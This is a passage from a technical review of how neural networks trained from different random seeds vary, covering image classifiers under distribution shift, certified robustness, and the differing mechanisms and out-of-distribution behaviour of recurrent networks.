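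Fine-tuning can be far less stable. On the paraphrase task MRPC, removing test-set noise reduces the standard deviation from 0.80 to 0.21 points for the smaller BERT, but only from 2.24 to 2.08 for the larger one. Keeping the best of several runs is therefore worthwhile for the larger model on this task but not for the smaller one.

Networks trained from different seeds can also differ in the mix of errors they make, even when their overall scores are similar. In *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026) trained a network twice, changing only the seed, to find blur, folds, pen marks and air bubbles on microscope slides. The two runs had F1 scores, which combine the share of flawed area found with the share of flagged area that is flawed, of 0.688 and 0.692. But on slides without any flaws, one run wrongly flagged 4.15% of the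 area and the other 2.82%, a difference too large to be explained by the choice of slides. A laboratory that has to recheck every flagged area would notice this difference, though two runs are too few to show how widely results vary across seeds.

Test-set noise also makes it harder to account for seed variation when comparing methods. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* adds a fixed variance for each method's seed to the usual sampling error. With a standard deviation of one point per method, its simulations suggest that a one-point lead is unconvincing however large the test set, and that a safe claim needs a lead of more than three points. But the one-point standard deviation comes from medical studies with between 16 and 188 test cases. On sets that small, part of the measured spread is probably test-set noise, which a larger set would reduce.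 The paper acknowledges that it may overstate the risk for large test sets.

### The same networks on new kinds of picture

Jordan's conclusion changes when the test images come from a different source than the training images. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and applied the estimator to five test sets. These included ImageNet-V2, which was collected later in an attempt to repeat the original method, and three sets that deliberately differ from the training data. The three are ObjectNet, ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings, and ImageNet-R, which mixes many styles, including sketches.

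| Test set | Estimated real standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

The variance in accuracy across runs is 13 times as large on sketches as on ImageNet-V2. Fifty runs would probably include two whose true accuracy on sketches differs by more than a percentage point.

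A run that does well on one kind of unfamiliar picture doesn't generally do well on other kinds. Across runs, scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain sketches, had a squared correlation of 0.14. For every other pair of test sets, it was below 0.01.

Jordan connects the larger spread to a theory by Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*. They distinguish shifts that require extrapolation, because the new inputs lie outside the range of the training data, from shifts that do not. A linear classifier shows why extrapolation depends on the seed. Suppose one corner pixel is black (zero) in every training picture. In the simplest form of training, each step changes a weight in proportion to its input, so the weight on that pixel stays at its random starting value. The output on a picture with a bright corner then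 depends on that starting value, which varies with the seed.

Pretraining can help in such cases because it replaces random starting weights with learned ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that pretraining does not correct failures caused by biases in the training data, which push every run towards the same mistake.

### Stress tests and underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues similarly distinguish structural failures, such as the reliance on surgeons' ink marks, from failures due to underspecification, where the data do not favour a network that also works elsewhere over others with the same score. They demonstrate underspecification mathematically in a simplified network whose first layer stays random. A small shift of the inputs, tailored to one trained network, can triple its error while barely affecting another network with the same in-distribution error.

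D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in practice using stress tests, test sets that each probe a particular property that matters in use. One was ImageNet-C, which applies artificial damage to the ordinary ImageNet test pictures at five levels of severity. They used the most severe level. The 50 networks described earlier used the standard ResNet-50 design. A second group was 30 fine-tuned copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on some 300 million images. All 30 started from the same pretrained weights but varied in the fine-tuning seed and the method of setting the new weights.

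| Test pictures | ResNet-50: mean accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | BiT: mean accuracy | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

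The spread on pixelated pictures is too large to be test-set noise. ImageNet-C has 50,000 pictures for each kind of corruption, so at 20% accuracy the binomial formula gives a spread of at most 0.18 points, less than a tenth of what the ResNet-50 runs showed. The ObjectNet spread is small enough to need a formal test. D'Amour and colleagues compared it with the spread expected if errors were scattered at random among the runs, and found that chance alone would rarely produce one as large ($p=0.002$). By the same test, the spread on ordinary ImageNet pictures was not unusual ($p=0.20$).

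BiT is much more accurate than ResNet-50 on every kind of damaged picture, but its accuracy is not consistently more stable between runs. It varies less than ResNet-50's on pixelated pictures and more on pictures with altered contrast. The altered-contrast result may be partly because ResNet-50 gets only 9% of those pictures right, which leaves its runs little room to differ.

Pairs of BiT runs disagreed on 6% of ImageNet pictures and 25% of ObjectNet pictures. Two runs agree on about 75% of ObjectNet pictures, but an average run labels only 52% correctly, so the two must give the same wrong label to at least 23% of the pictures. The minimum is also 23% for ResNet-50, whose runs agree on 49% of ObjectNet pictures and label 26% correctly.

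The medical evidence is weaker because the test sets are smaller. D'Amour and colleagues started the ten retinal networks from weights pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on photographs from the United States and India. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a healthy one. The greater spread in AUC on the unfamiliar camera was statistically significant ($p=0.007$), but that camera's test set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set. Test-set noise alone would make the standard deviation about 3.6 times as large on the smaller set, and a test that only compares the two standard deviations does not clearly rule out this explanation. The change in calibration, which appeared only on the new camera, is better evidence that these networks process its images differently.

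D'Amour and colleagues also tested ten networks that classify skin conditions, and here they accounted for the size of each group by shuffling the skin-type labels among the test images. Accuracy varied across the networks more than chance would suggest for one of the four skin types tested ($p=0.03$). One such result in four tests is not strong evidence, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

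### When runs split into two groups

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, found a case where some runs generalised and others did much worse at deciding whether two objects in a picture were identical. The networks had been pretrained with CLIP, a method that teaches a network to match images with their captions. The researchers fine-tuned each network on one kind of object and tested it on three others. The four kinds were random closed outlines ("squiggles"), handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of real objects.

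A vision transformer fine-tuned on squiggles gave the best results. Its median accuracy over five seeds was 99.6% on new squiggles and between 96.7% and 99.1% on the other three kinds of object, but one of the five runs did substantially worse on all three. A convolutional network fine-tuned on handwritten characters showed the same pattern, with two poor runs out of five. No other combination of network and training objects split so clearly into good and poor runs on all three unfamiliar sets.

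The median doesn't reflect this split, since it would stay the same however badly the one poor run did. Five runs are also too few to estimate precisely how common poor runs are, because one failure in five is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from below 1% to about 70%.

Tartaglini and colleagues report that only the order of the training data varied between these runs, and conclude that the order determines whether a network finds the general solution. The results show that a change of order is enough to alter the outcome, but not that order matters more than other sources of randomness. Summers and Dinneen found that one source of randomness produces about as much variation as another, and this also held in Jordan's long CIFAR-10 training runs. Any small disturbance might therefore have moved a same-different run from one group to the other.

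### Certified robustness

Image classifiers retrained from different seeds vary most in certified robustness, which concerns very small changes to familiar images rather than images from a new source. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports the share of 100 ordinary test images for which a program called a verifier proved that changing each pixel by up to a fixed limit would not alter the classifier's prediction.

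The standard deviation of about 29 points in certified robustness mentioned earlier comes from ten networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. Test-set noise cannot explain the spread in certified robustness, because the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of at most 5 points for 100 images. In the paper's repeat of Jordan's split-half test, with 50 images in each half, the correlation between the two scores was at least 0.97, so here the networks that scored higher on one half also tended to score higher on the other.

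The contrast with accuracy is real, but two features of the experiment exaggerate it. Training stopped once a network reached 99.4% test accuracy, which kept the accuracies close together. The certified share also falls steeply as the permitted change grows, from an average of 82% at a size of 0.006 to 22% at 0.008, so a difference of 29 points corresponds to a difference of only about 0.001, or roughly a seventh, in the size of change a network can withstand. A missing proof does not always mean that a network is fragile, because the verifier was limited to five minutes per image.

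The results were less dramatic on a second task, detecting frost in pictures of Mars's surface. The paper's main figure, a standard deviation of 11.8 points, is for the largest of six sizes of change. At the other five sizes, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, and noise from using 100 images could alone produce one of 4 to 5 points. The split-half correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, but with ten networks, a correlation below about 0.63 is hard to distinguish from zero.

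### Which inputs each reading applies to

Jordan's result suggests that run-to-run variance is little cause for concern on new pictures from the same source as the training data, provided that training is long and stable and only average accuracy matters. The result is less reassuring for anyone who depends on the answer for a particular picture. One of the two test images in Jordan's example was classified correctly by 36% of the runs, so whether a given network gets it right depends on the seed, even though all the networks are about equally accurate overall.

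The more worrying view, that networks with equal scores can still be unreliable, fits inputs that the training data did not cover. Neither ordinary test scores nor scores on a different kind of unfamiliar image help much in choosing among runs for such inputs. The choice requires examples from the setting where the network will be used.

Most of the accuracy these classifiers lose on out-of-distribution images is lost in every run, so choosing a better seed recovers only a little of it. ResNet-50's accuracy is 56 percentage points lower on pixelated images than on ordinary ones, and the best of 50 runs would typically beat the average on pixelated images by about 5 points. On ObjectNet, accuracy is 50 points lower than on ImageNet, and the best of 50 runs would typically beat the average by about half a point.

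## Recurrent networks tested beyond their trained range

A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step and carries its internal activity forward, so an experimenter can test it outside its trained range by running it for longer than in training. Small recurrent networks also have few enough units for researchers to work out why two independently trained networks with the same training score respond differently to longer sequences.

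The activity of all the units at one moment is the network's state. At each time step *t*, the network computes a new state from the previous state and the current input,

$$h_t=F(h_{t-1},x_t),$$

and its output is a weighted sum of the units' activity. A fixed point is a state that this update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. It is stable if nearby states move towards it, like a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl, and unstable if some of them move away. A slow point is a state that changes so little per step that it is practically fixed for the length of the task. A limit cycle is a closed loop of states that the network goes round again and again. A network can remember a number by resting at a fixed or slow point, or by going round a cycle reserved for that number.

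### Two neurons and one deadline

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, began with a network of only two neurons, whose state changes continuously according to

$$\dot{x}=-x+W\tanh(x).$$

The first term makes activity decay, and the second feeds it back through the four weights in $W$. The state starts at (1, 0), and training penalises only its squared distance from (0, 1) at time *T* = 10. The researchers trained 10,000 of these networks. The runs differ only in their initial weights, because with a single training example there is no data order to vary.

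Some of the trained networks have a stable fixed point near the target, so the state arrives there and stays. Others have a limit cycle that passes near the target, and the state keeps circling. In still others, activity grows, passes through the target and gradually decays to zero. The states of all these networks are in almost the same place at *T* = 10, so the training loss does not distinguish them, but they move apart afterwards.

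A simpler network shows the same effect in exact numbers. Let each step multiply the state by a matrix, $x_{t+1}=Wx_t$, starting from (1, 0), and require the state to be (0, 1) after two steps. For any number *s* except zero, these weights meet the requirement exactly:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1/s&s\end{pmatrix}.$$

From step 1 onwards the first coordinate is zero, and the second takes these values:

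| *s* | Step 1 | Step 2 (trained) | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

All three networks have zero training loss, but their outputs differ widely at step 5. The task sets no target at that step, so none of them is wrong. Only the first network generalises if the intended job was to hold the value, while the third comes closest if it was to produce a brief pulse. The result also depends on which step is tested, because the first two networks agree at every even step and disagree at every odd one.

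Any gradual change of *s* from 1 to −1 must pass through zero, where 1/*s* is infinite. Turner and colleagues show that such gaps are typical of this linear network. The task fixes only part of the two-step matrix $W^2$, and a matrix can have two or four square roots, so the solutions lie on separate branches. In the full two-neuron network, too, some solutions form a continuous surface and others lie on isolated islands. The epidemic model described earlier has no such islands, because its transmission rate and infectious period can change smoothly from one fit to any other.

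The solutions that networks learn also depend on their design. When the researchers replaced the tanh function with one that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged, no network learned a limit cycle, and in some networks activity grew without limit after the deadline.

### Longer delays and larger pulses

Turner and colleagues then trained 400 networks on each of three tasks inspired by neuroscience experiments. In interval reproduction, the network receives a "Ready" pulse and, 20 to 50 steps later, a "Set" pulse. It must then wait for the same interval and produce a "Go" pulse. In interval discrimination, it must report which of two waits of 10 to 30 steps was longer. In delayed discrimination, it receives two pulses with heights between 2 and 10, separated by a delay of up to 24 steps, and must report which was higher. Training stopped when the mean squared error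 fell to 0.0001 or after 10,000 passes through the data.

The researchers tested the trained networks on longer intervals, longer delays and higher pulses than those used in training. Two of the interval-reproduction networks had different mechanisms, which did no harm in training but led to different responses outside the trained range.

In one network, the Ready pulse starts the state along a path that ends in a Go pulse. The Set pulse moves the state back to an earlier point on that path, from which it takes as long to reach the end as the time between the Ready and Set pulses. This works for every interval used in training. If the Set pulse comes much later than it did in training, the state reaches the end of the path first, and the network produces its Go pulse before the Set pulse arrives.

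In the other network, the state follows an almost circular path between Ready and Set. This path is the start of a limit cycle, so the state goes round repeatedly if the wait is long enough. Because the state is the same after each full turn, the network cannot distinguish two long intervals that differ by exactly one turn. It also produces a second Go pulse if another Set pulse follows the first Go, a behaviour that no test within the training format would show.

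Networks trained on delayed discrimination differed in a similar way. One network stored the height of the first pulse at a slow point, with a different point for each height, and another stored it as a limit cycle. Training used variable delays, so the second pulse could arrive at any stage of the cycle, and both networks still compared the heights correctly. When the pulses were higher and the delays longer than in training, the output of the cycling network began to oscillate. In interval discrimination, a network's activity in training was less clearly linked to its responses outside the trained range.

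### Sorting the networks into types

Inspecting 1,200 networks by eye would be slow and subjective, so Turner and colleagues wrote a program that reduces each network to a small graph of states. The program first lets the network run without input. It then inserts input pulses wherever the task allows them and follows each resulting path until the state repeats or nearly stops moving. It merges paths that come very close together relative to how far the state moves in one step. Finally, it applies a list of rules to remove redundant parts until it can remove no more. Each node of the finished graph stands for states with the same output and the same possible pasts and futures. Each arrow stands for an input pulse or the passage of time without one.

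Networks with the same graph count as one type. The researchers repeated the interval-reproduction task with two other designs, GRU and LSTM, whose learned gates control how much of the old state carries over to the next step.

| Task and design | Main types | Share of the 400 networks | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval reproduction, plain | 4 | 93% | 0.37 |
| Interval reproduction, LSTM | 5 | 87% | 0.52 |
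| Interval reproduction, GRU | 5 | 87% | 0.61 |
| Interval discrimination, plain | 4 | 88% | 0.45 |
| Delayed discrimination, plain | 8 | 69% | 0.46 |

The exact number of types depends on the method, and a looser threshold for merging paths would give fewer. The graphs leave out how long each stage lasts, so two networks of the same type can still differ in timing. The 400 plain networks also came in four sizes, from 20 to 50 units, so some of the variety may come from size instead of the seed. Huang and colleagues later found that width affects the spread. The types describe how a network responds to unfamiliar inputs, but the counts do not show how many networks reproduced a longer interval correctly.

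The network's design affected which types were common. The most common type among the GRU networks did not occur in any of the 400 plain networks, although some types appeared in all three designs.

The last column of the table shows how well activity on trained inputs predicts a network's type. The researchers measured features such as how sharply the state's path curves, how fast the state is moving at the end of a wait, and how similar the paths in the two waits are. They trained a classifier on these features for 90% of the networks, tested it on the other 10%, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. Cohen's kappa compares the classifier's accuracy $p_o$ with the accuracy $p_e$ expected by chance:

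$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

A kappa of 0.37 means the classifier's accuracy was 37% of the way from chance to perfect. With two equally common types, that would be an accuracy of about 69%.

The score for plain networks on interval reproduction is low partly because the classifier confused the two most common types. These types behave alike on the trained intervals and differ only after the Go pulse, so the features contain little information to separate them. On interval discrimination, the classifier could distinguish networks with limit cycles from those without.

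### A task with one mechanism and many error rates

The researchers found no such link on a fourth task, context-dependent integration. The network receives two noisy streams of numbers and a cue that selects one of them, and it must output the running total of the selected stream. All the networks solved this in much the same way, by learning an approximate line attractor, which is a row of slow points along which the state moves forwards or backwards as the total rises or falls.

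Turner and colleagues tested these networks with five artificial input patterns that each sum to zero, so the correct final output was always zero. The errors varied widely, even among networks with very low training error. Longer training reduced the variation but left it much larger than the variation in training error. Five measurements of each network's internal activity, such as how much information it kept about earlier inputs, did not correlate significantly with the errors on the artificial patterns.

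On the timing tasks, a sharply curved path can be a sign of a limit cycle, which completely changes how a network responds to a long wait. The integration networks all use the same mechanism and differ only in how accurately they carry it out, and none of the five measurements captured that accuracy. Networks that share a mechanism can therefore still make different errors on unfamiliar inputs.

### Why an earlier study found shared dynamics

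Two years earlier, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). They trained 2,880 networks per task, using 30 seeds for each of 96 combinations of design, size and training settings. The tasks were context-dependent integration, producing a sine wave at a requested frequency, and a three-bit memory. In the memory task, three input channels occasionally carry a pulse of +1 or −1, and the network must continuously output the value of the last pulse on each channel.

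The shape traced out by the networks' states differed systematically between designs. By this measure, a trained network could resemble an untrained one more than it resembled a trained network with a different activation function. The arrangement of fixed points was much more uniform. On the memory task, a typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three bits, laid out like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between them directed the state from one corner to another when a pulse arrived.

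Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared these arrangements by recording how often a small push away from each fixed point led to each of the others. Their method requires the networks to have the same number of fixed points, so on the memory task they discarded those with an unusual number, fewer than 10% of the total. Their finding of a shared structure therefore excludes the networks most likely to be exceptions. It is still strong evidence about the rest, and it implies that they vary little on at least one unfamiliar test, since a network at a stable fixed point will hold its memory through a gap of any length.

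Turner and colleagues call the two sets of results only "superficially opposite" and suggest two reasons for the difference: the choice of tasks and the use of unexpected inputs. In their own integration experiment, they gave the networks unexpected inputs and still found differences only of degree. This suggests that the tasks account for the difference in mechanisms, and that unexpected inputs reveal its consequences.

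They also conjecture that solutions vary more when a task requires an informative output only at the end, as the timing and comparison tasks do, because the network's activity is free until then. The 2019 tasks require an informative output at every moment. Neither study varied this requirement while keeping the rest of a task the same, and later results fit the conjecture poorly. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms. This task requires output almost throughout, yet the switching mechanism varied from run to run. However, their loss constrained only the output's frequency band, which left the exact waveform free. A memory task described below requires an informative output only at the end, yet every ordinary run produced the same solution.

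### Output weights and freedom inside the network

How much the runs differ internally also depends on a setting that experimenters often leave at its default value. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, write the output *z* as a product of three quantities:

$$z=\rho\,\lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert.$$

Here $\lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert$ is the size of the output weights, $\lVert x\rVert$ is the size of the network's activity, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. Suppose the output must be 1 and the activity has size 10. If the output weights have size 0.1, the correlation must be 1, so the network's main activity has to follow the output. The researchers call these dynamics aligned. They call the dynamics oblique when the output weights are large. With weights of size 10, for example, the correlation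 must be 0.01, so the output barely constrains the main activity.

The researchers trained five aligned and five oblique networks on each of five tasks. On every task, the oblique networks differed more from one another than the aligned ones did, though the size of the gap varied. On the task of producing clockwise or anticlockwise rotation, the aligned runs had nearly identical activity apart from its orientation, while the oblique runs looked visibly different. The measured differences were largest on the memory task, but there the researchers saw no difference in kind between the solutions, only more noise in the oblique runs.

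Aligned and oblique networks also respond differently to disturbances. Schuessler and colleagues briefly pushed each network's state in the direction that the output weights read. The oblique network's output jumped more at first but soon returned to normal, whereas the aligned network showed a lasting change. The more varied networks were therefore more robust on this test. Common software sets large initial output weights by default, so retraining a network with these settings tends to produce more internal variety than starting with small output weights.

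### Solutions that new seeds do not reach

When every seed gives the same solution, it is tempting to conclude that the task allows no other. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested this by training networks to solve a task in a way that earlier networks had not. They first train a reference network in the ordinary way. They then train a second one with an added penalty:

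$$\mathcal{L}'=\mathcal{L}+\lambda\,S(R_2,R_1).$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the activity of the reference network and the new one, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $S$ is the share of the variation in the reference network's activity that a linear formula can predict from the new network's activity. The calculation leaves out the part of the activity that directly produces the output, because any two networks that solve the task must share it. Predicting in the other direction would let the new network lower its penalty by keeping a copy of the reference network's solution and adding a lot of irrelevant activity. A third network is penalised for resembling either of the first two.

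For comparison, the researchers trained 40 ordinary networks per task, with ten seeds for each of four initial weight sizes. All 40 learned line attractors on context-dependent integration and the cube of fixed points on the three-bit memory. The third task was to remember an angle through a delay and report it when a signal disappeared. All the ordinary networks stored the angle on a ring of slow points. The penalised networks solved the same tasks with oscillating activity, without relying on stable fixed points or slow points to store information.

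The researchers then varied the amount of noise, the length of the trials and the share of the angle task taken up by the delay. The ordinary networks usually did better under the training conditions. When noise was high, the third network moderately outperformed them on integration and also had an advantage on the three-bit memory task. On the angle task, the second network did much better than the ordinary ones when both noise and memory demand were high, and much worse when memory demand was low. The third network never beat the ordinary ones on the angle task. These comparisons are weak evidence that the method finds more robust solutions in general, because they set 40 ordinary networks against only two alternatives per task, and which alternative did better varied between tasks. They do show that some solutions missed by 40 ordinary runs respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

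The spread across seeds therefore measures the variety of solutions that a training procedure tends to reach, which can be much smaller than the variety that the training data allow. Qian and Pehlevan cite a related result by Pagan and colleagues, who trained a large population of networks on one decision task and found that the networks covered only a small part of the range of solutions compatible with brain recordings. The penalty method has so far been tried only on tasks where ordinary runs agree, and not on timing tasks, where they already differ.

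### Memories that are efficient or robust

In *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (2026), the same researchers, Qian and Pehlevan, later examined why ordinary training favours some solutions over others. They study a linear network that receives a pulse and must output the pulse's size after a delay τ. As in the two-neuron example, nothing constrains the output at any other time.

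The solution with the smallest weights stores the pulse in a single pattern of activity that persists through the delay. Ordinary training from small initial weights finds a similar solution. The solution with the least total activity instead passes a faint signal through a long chain of patterns, amplifies it just in time for the readout and then lets it die away. Adding enough units to the chain can make the total activity as small as desired.

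Low activity makes the memory sensitive to noise. At any moment in the delay, let *x* be the activity caused by a pulse of size 1, and let *q* measure how strongly a small nudge to each unit would change the final output. Because the network is linear, the final output equals the product *q* · *x*, which must be 1 throughout the delay. If the activity is small, the sensitivity must be large. Adding up the squared sizes of *x* and *q* over time gives a total activity cost $E_x$ and a total noise sensitivity $E_q$, which satisfy

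$$E_x E_q\ge\tau^2.$$

A network at this limit must double its sensitivity to noise to halve its activity cost. The exact bound holds only for linear networks, but the nonlinear networks the researchers trained showed roughly the same trade-off.

They also trained networks to match a one-dimensional summary of activity recorded from the motor cortex of mice. The mice had to remember a left or right cue, wait for a "go" signal and then respond. Training covered each trial only until just after the go signal, and the researchers compared the networks' later output with the recordings. Networks under strong pressure to keep activity low produced outputs that decayed too quickly, and those under strong pressure to keep weights small produced outputs that did not decay. When the researchers delayed or withheld the go signal, only networks trained with noise kept a stable memory of the cue through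 the longer wait, as the mice's recorded activity did.

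## Behavioural degeneracy in 3,400 recurrent networks

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained on the same task shared a mechanism, whereas Turner and colleagues found several mechanisms per task. To learn which conditions lead to which result, Huang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) trained 3,400 recurrent networks under varying conditions and measured how much the networks differed in their performance on longer trials, their internal activity and their weights. One change to training made the networks' internal activity more alike but their performance on longer trials more varied.

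### Four tasks and 68 conditions

| Task | Input | Required output | OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-bit flip-flop | Occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on N channels | The last pulse on each channel | Trial twice as long |
| Delayed discrimination | Two pulses of different heights, separated by a delay | Which pulse was higher | Delay twice as long |
| Sine wave generation | A constant that specifies a frequency | A sine wave of that frequency | Trial twice as long |
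| Path integration | Direction and speed of movement at each step | The current position | Trial twice as long |

The tasks require different amounts of memory. Huang and colleagues estimated these amounts by training a small network to predict the next target output from the current target output and a limited number of recent inputs. The flip-flop and path integration tasks needed one step of input, the sine wave task needed two, and delayed discrimination needed 25.

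The networks are plain recurrent networks, which compute each new state as

$$h_t=\tanh(W_h h_{t-1}+W_x x_t+b),$$

where $W_h$ holds the recurrent weights between units, $W_x$ the input weights and $b$ a constant for each unit. The researchers trained 50 runs in each of 68 conditions. Fifteen conditions vary the complexity of the task, 15 the strength of feature learning, 12 the width of the network (its number of units) and 26 the penalties on its weights.

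Training continued until the mean squared error reached a threshold set for each task, near the lowest level the networks could achieve, and then for three more passes. In the 2024 version of the paper, the thresholds ranged from 0.0005 for the flip-flop to 0.3 for path integration in three dimensions. Path integration in two dimensions had a stricter threshold of 0.1, so the two path integration tasks were not compared at equal loss.

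Within a condition, the networks' final training losses were usually close but not identical. In the width experiments, the standard deviation of the final training loss was 3% to 6% of its mean on three tasks and 16% to 18% on the sine wave. It was 12% to 17% for delayed discrimination with weight penalties. Some of the OOD spread in these cases could come from differences already present at the end of training.

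### Behaviour, dynamics and weights

Behavioural degeneracy is, as before, the standard deviation of the runs' OOD losses. For internal activity, the researchers used Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced to compare how the states of two networks change over time instead of the shapes they trace out. The method first records each network's states on the training trials and keeps the main patterns of activity, enough to account for 99% of the variance. It then joins each state to several earlier ones, because recent history helps to predict what comes next. Next, it finds the matrix $A$ that best predicts each step from the one before, so that the next state is approximately $A$ times the present one. The distance between two networks is

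$$d_{\text{DSA}}(A_1,A_2)=\min_{Q}\lVert A_1-QA_2Q^{-1}\rVert_F.$$

$Q$ ranges over all rotations and reflections, and the subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Two networks whose activity circles at the same speed in different planes therefore have a distance of zero. If one network holds a number unchanged ($A=1$) and another loses a tenth of it at each step ($A=0.9$), the distance is 0.1, and no rotation can reduce it. Dynamical degeneracy is the average distance over all pairs of runs (1,225 pairs for 50 runs).

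A low DSA distance is good evidence of similar dynamics, but a larger one doesn't necessarily mean a different mechanism. When Qian and Pehlevan applied DSA to their 40 ordinary networks trained on context-dependent integration, the networks grouped loosely by the size of their initial weights, even though all had learned line attractors.

Weight degeneracy is the average distance between the recurrent weight matrices of two runs after matching up their units:

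$$d_{\text{weight}}(W_1,W_2)=\min_{P}\lVert W_1-PW_2P^{\top}\rVert_F.$$

$P$ ranges over all ways of renumbering the units. The units must be matched because their numbering is arbitrary. The 2024 version allowed the rows and columns of the matrix to take different orders, which could pair one unit's incoming connections with another unit's outgoing ones. The final version uses the same order for both.

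Like renumbering the units, reversing the sign of a unit and of all its connections leaves a network's output unchanged, because tanh(−*x*) = −tanh(*x*). If two units excite each other with weights of 1, reversing one of them changes both weights to −1. The distance between the original and changed matrices is 2.8, twice the size of either matrix, although the networks behave identically.

Some weight changes also make little difference on one task but matter on others. In *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, Dräger (2026) removed selected connections between patterns of activity in trained tanh networks. On a copying task, some networks lost little accuracy without certain connections, while other connections were essential. The dispensable connections differed between tasks and between trained networks. A large distance between two networks' weights can therefore include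 many differences that hardly affect what the networks do.

### Directions of change

The study's main results are the directions in which the three measures moved as each factor increased.

| Factor increased | Dynamical degeneracy | Weight degeneracy | Behavioural degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Feature learning | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Width, with feature learning held constant | Falls | Falls | Falls |
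| Low-rank or sparsity penalty | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Dynamics became more consistent in every row, but this result depends on comparing how activity changes over time. When Huang and colleagues instead treated each moment's activity as a separate sample, the differences between runs had no uniform relationship with the four factors. They had expected this, since networks can carry out the same computation with differently shaped activity.

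### Harder tasks and the Contravariance Principle

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins proposed the Contravariance Principle, the idea that harder tasks have fewer possible solutions, so systems that solve them should be more alike. Huang and colleagues made their tasks harder mainly by adding independent channels. In the three-bit flip-flop task, for example, a network has to remember three values at once.

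In the 2024 version, they measured complexity by the Shannon entropy of the target output, which is the average number of bits needed to specify it:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is how often the output takes value $k$. A flip-flop channel that is equally often at +1 and −1 has an entropy of one bit. Independent channels add, so three channels have three bits. Dynamical degeneracy fell as output entropy rose, both within tasks and between them.

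The comparison between tasks is less reliable because the scale of the DSA distance depends on settings that differed between tasks. It does agree with Turner and colleagues' conjecture that solutions vary more when a task requires an informative output only at the end of a trial. Of the four tasks, only delayed discrimination has that property, and its dynamics varied most.

The researchers added difficulty in two other ways. One was an auxiliary loss, which gives the network an extra target to meet. On delayed discrimination, they required the network to output the difference between the two pulses as well as its sign. Networks trained only on the sign ended in one of two resting states, while those given the extra target arranged their states along a line according to the size of the difference. The extra target made the networks' dynamics more alike but their weights less alike.

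The other was a longer delay in training. In a February 2026 post about the study, Huang and Rajan list this among the demands that made dynamics and OOD behaviour more consistent. The 2024 version reported that changing the delay left degeneracy unchanged, so the evidence on delay is less settled.

The dynamical results support the principle well. They held on all four tasks, and the researchers found the same trend on a chaotic prediction task and in GRU networks trained on sine waves. However, the results cover only solutions that ordinary training reaches, and the penalised networks reached other solutions even for the three-bit flip-flop. Qian and Pehlevan suggest training networks on several tasks at once to see whether greater demands make these other solutions harder to find.

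The behavioural results are harder to interpret because mean squared error normally averages over all output channels, so adding channels can reduce the spread through averaging alone. If a run's errors on different channels were unrelated, going from one channel to four would halve the standard deviation of the average, even if the network handled each channel as before. Runs that do badly on one channel probably tend to do badly on others, so the actual reduction would be smaller. Reporting the spread for each channel separately would remove this effect.

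Weights moved in the opposite direction from the principle's prediction. Huang and Rajan suggest that a harder task requires training to adjust the weights in more independent directions, which leaves the solutions further apart. Harder tasks also moved the weights further from their random starting values, and distance travelled alone can separate two runs. If the runs move by $m_1$ and $m_2$ in unrelated directions from starting points a distance $d_0$ apart, they end up about

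$$\sqrt{d_0^2+m_1^2+m_2^2}$$

apart. Starting 10 units apart, two runs that each move 3 units end about 11 apart, and two that each move 10 units end about 17 apart. Weight degeneracy can therefore rise simply because training changes the weights more.

### Lazy learning and feature learning

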